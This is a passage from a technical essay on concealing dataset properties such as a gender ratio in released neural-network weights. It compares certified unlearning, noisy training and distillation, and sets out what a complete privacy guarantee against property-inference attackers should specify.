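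$$\epsilon_K \le \epsilon_0 \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} c_k\Big)$$

where $c_k$ is the progress in step $k$ and $q$ is the order of the Rényi divergence, the measure of distance they use. The loss must be smooth, and the owner must have used the same noisy process for the original training, ideally until it converged. The proof therefore does not cover a model that the owner trained in the ordinary way.

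For neural networks, the guaranteed progress per step is also far too small. With a radius of 1, a step size of 0.01 and a noise level $\sigma$ of 0.1, it can fall below $e^{-20{,}000}$. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is too loose to use, and they tested the method only on logistic regression. Deleting 100 records at once took up to about 2,500 steps in those tests, compared with 10,000 for retraining. This comparison favours the edit, because they deliberately started retraining from weights that averaged 1,000, far from a good model.

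Hiding a ratio is also a larger task than deleting 100 records. For a bowl-shaped loss, their bound on $\epsilon_0$ grows with the square of the share of records that differ. That share was 0.2% in their larger dataset and would be 17% for the 2,500 women, which makes the bound about 7,000 times as large. The owner can make up for this by running more steps, since the distance shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

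*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* removes most of the assumptions. Its method limits the size of every gradient to $C_1$, so with a learning rate of $\gamma$, the gradients can push two models apart by at most $2\gamma C_1$ per step, whatever the shape of the loss. Shrinking the weights slightly at each step can bring the models together faster than the gradients separate them, and noise hides the remaining difference. The owner then trains without noise to restore accuracy. The method is meant for deleting records, but the proof covers any two starting models of limited size, so it applies directly to a ratio if the owner uses only neutral data for the further training. *Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (2023) brings the underlying technique, privacy amplification by iteration, into the Pufferfish framework.

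The table shows how many passes through the data a small network with 20,000 weights needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. The last column is for a variant that limits the size of the weights instead of the gradients.

| Target accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once | Noisy training, limited gradients | Noisy training, limited weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
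| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

Editing saves less computation compared with retraining as the target accuracy rises. When the experimenters edited only the last layers of a larger network and left its publicly trained layers unchanged, they needed 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy on photographs in 100 categories. Retraining took 34, so editing needed far more than a tenth as many passes.

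Even these savings may not come from the old model. In one run that the paper details, every noisy step halved the weights, so only about a billionth of their original values remained after 30 steps. Each step also added noise with a total size of about 35, while the gradients could contribute at most 0.1. The later training may have started from practically random weights that happened to be a better starting point than the ones used for retraining. This seems more likely than the paper's suggestion that useful information survived.

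*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) gives a general reason to expect this. Suppose an edit produces nearly the same distribution of models from any starting weights, with no two distributions more than 0.1 apart. If the edit reaches the target accuracy 95% of the time from the trained model, it must also reach it at least 85% of the time from random weights. Running the edit from random weights is a way of retraining, so an edit with such a guarantee can't be much faster than the fastest possible retraining. This argument comes closest of those here to proving the strong form of the conjecture, but it applies only to guarantees that hold for every starting model.

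The argument might not apply to a guarantee that covers only properly trained models. Dolgova and Stich train ten pairs of models, one of each pair on the full data and the other on altered data, and measure the distance between their final weights. Using this distance instead of the worst case lets them add less noise. They also add noise to one block of weights at a time, because adding it to all the weights at once had cut a small image classifier's accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and 300 more training steps did not restore it.

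In a test that deleted one category of photographs this way, the edited model was 83.4% accurate, compared with 86.1% for a retrained one, and the edit took 0.85 minutes instead of 46. This meets the limit on computation suggested earlier for the conjecture, but the loss of accuracy exceeds the limit of one point. The certificate holds only if the measured distance is right, and the 0.85 minutes do not seem to include training the 20 models used to measure it. To hide a ratio, an owner would train the pairs on the two candidate ratios, which saves computation only if the measurement is reused for many models. Still, this is the most promising of the routes and the obvious one to try on a ratio.

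### Distillation into a new network

An owner can also avoid the old weights altogether. In distillation, a new network, the student, learns to copy the answers of the finished model, the teacher. Suppose that the inputs, the student's starting weights and the rest of the procedure do not depend on the secret. The student then depends on the private data only through the teacher's answers. By the data-processing inequality, with $Z_b$ for those answers and $V_b$ for the student's weights under property $b$,

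$$d(V_0, V_1) \le d(Z_0, Z_1)$$

An attacker who has all of the student's weights can therefore do no better than the best attacker who sees the teacher's answers to the same inputs, so distillation reduces a white-box attack on the student to a black-box attack on the teacher.

Distillation could help a great deal with properties that show in the weights but hardly at all in the outputs, as wavy hair did in the attacks by Suri and colleagues. It could also complete an edit that changes only the outputs, because training a student on the edited model's answers doesn't push it to copy the leftover incoming weights of a disconnected neuron.

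A property that affects the teacher's answers passes to the student. The owner can hide it by adding random errors to the answers, but this takes many errors. Suppose the teacher answers yes or no to 10,000 inputs, and the property reliably changes 100 of the answers. To limit the advantage to 0.1, the owner would have to reverse each answer with a probability of 49.4%, which would leave the student almost nothing to learn. An owner who knew which 100 inputs were affected could leave them out, but finding them all is the same problem as finding every direction in the weights.

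Distillation also takes about as much compute as retraining, unless the student is much smaller than the teacher. Its practical benefit is that the neutral inputs need no labels, so an owner who already has enough labelled neutral data should retrain on that data instead.

### The terms of a guarantee

A claim of protection against every attacker is incomplete unless it specifies the following.

- The properties, including every pair of values that attackers must not be able to tell apart, and anything else that may differ between the two populations. A proof that assumes particular data distributions should also say what happens if they are wrong. Chen and Ohrimenko show that if the assumed probabilities are off by a factor of up to $e^{\lambda}$, $\epsilon$ rises by $2\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a limit of 0.1 on the advantage becomes 0.2.
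- The attacker's access. This may be a certain number of queries or all the weights, and it includes other released files, such as a tokenizer.
- What the attacker knows. The guarantee should hold for someone who knows the defence and all its settings except the random numbers. Pufferfish covers only attackers whose beliefs are on the owner's list of distributions. The measure behind *QuanText*, called Statistic Maximal Leakage, covers any prior beliefs and unlimited computing power.
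- The utility that remains, on a stated test and in comparison with a model retrained on neutral data. As Dolgova and Stich note, a certificate of indistinguishability says nothing about whether the model is any good.
- The full cost, including shadow models, the pairs of models used to measure distances, and the collection of neutral data.
- The number of releases. If an owner publishes 100 copies of the same weights, each with fresh noise, an attacker can average them and raise an advantage of 0.1 to 0.79. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, construct a worse case. Applied to a ratio, the owner publishes two datasets side by side, the first always with 50% women and the second with 33%. One is real and the other is a random decoy, so a single release reveals nothing about which ratio is the true one. If the owner repeats this with a new decoy, the real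 dataset is the one that appears twice. Bai and colleagues prove that for the losses from separate releases merely to add up, a method must also satisfy inequalities like those of differential privacy.
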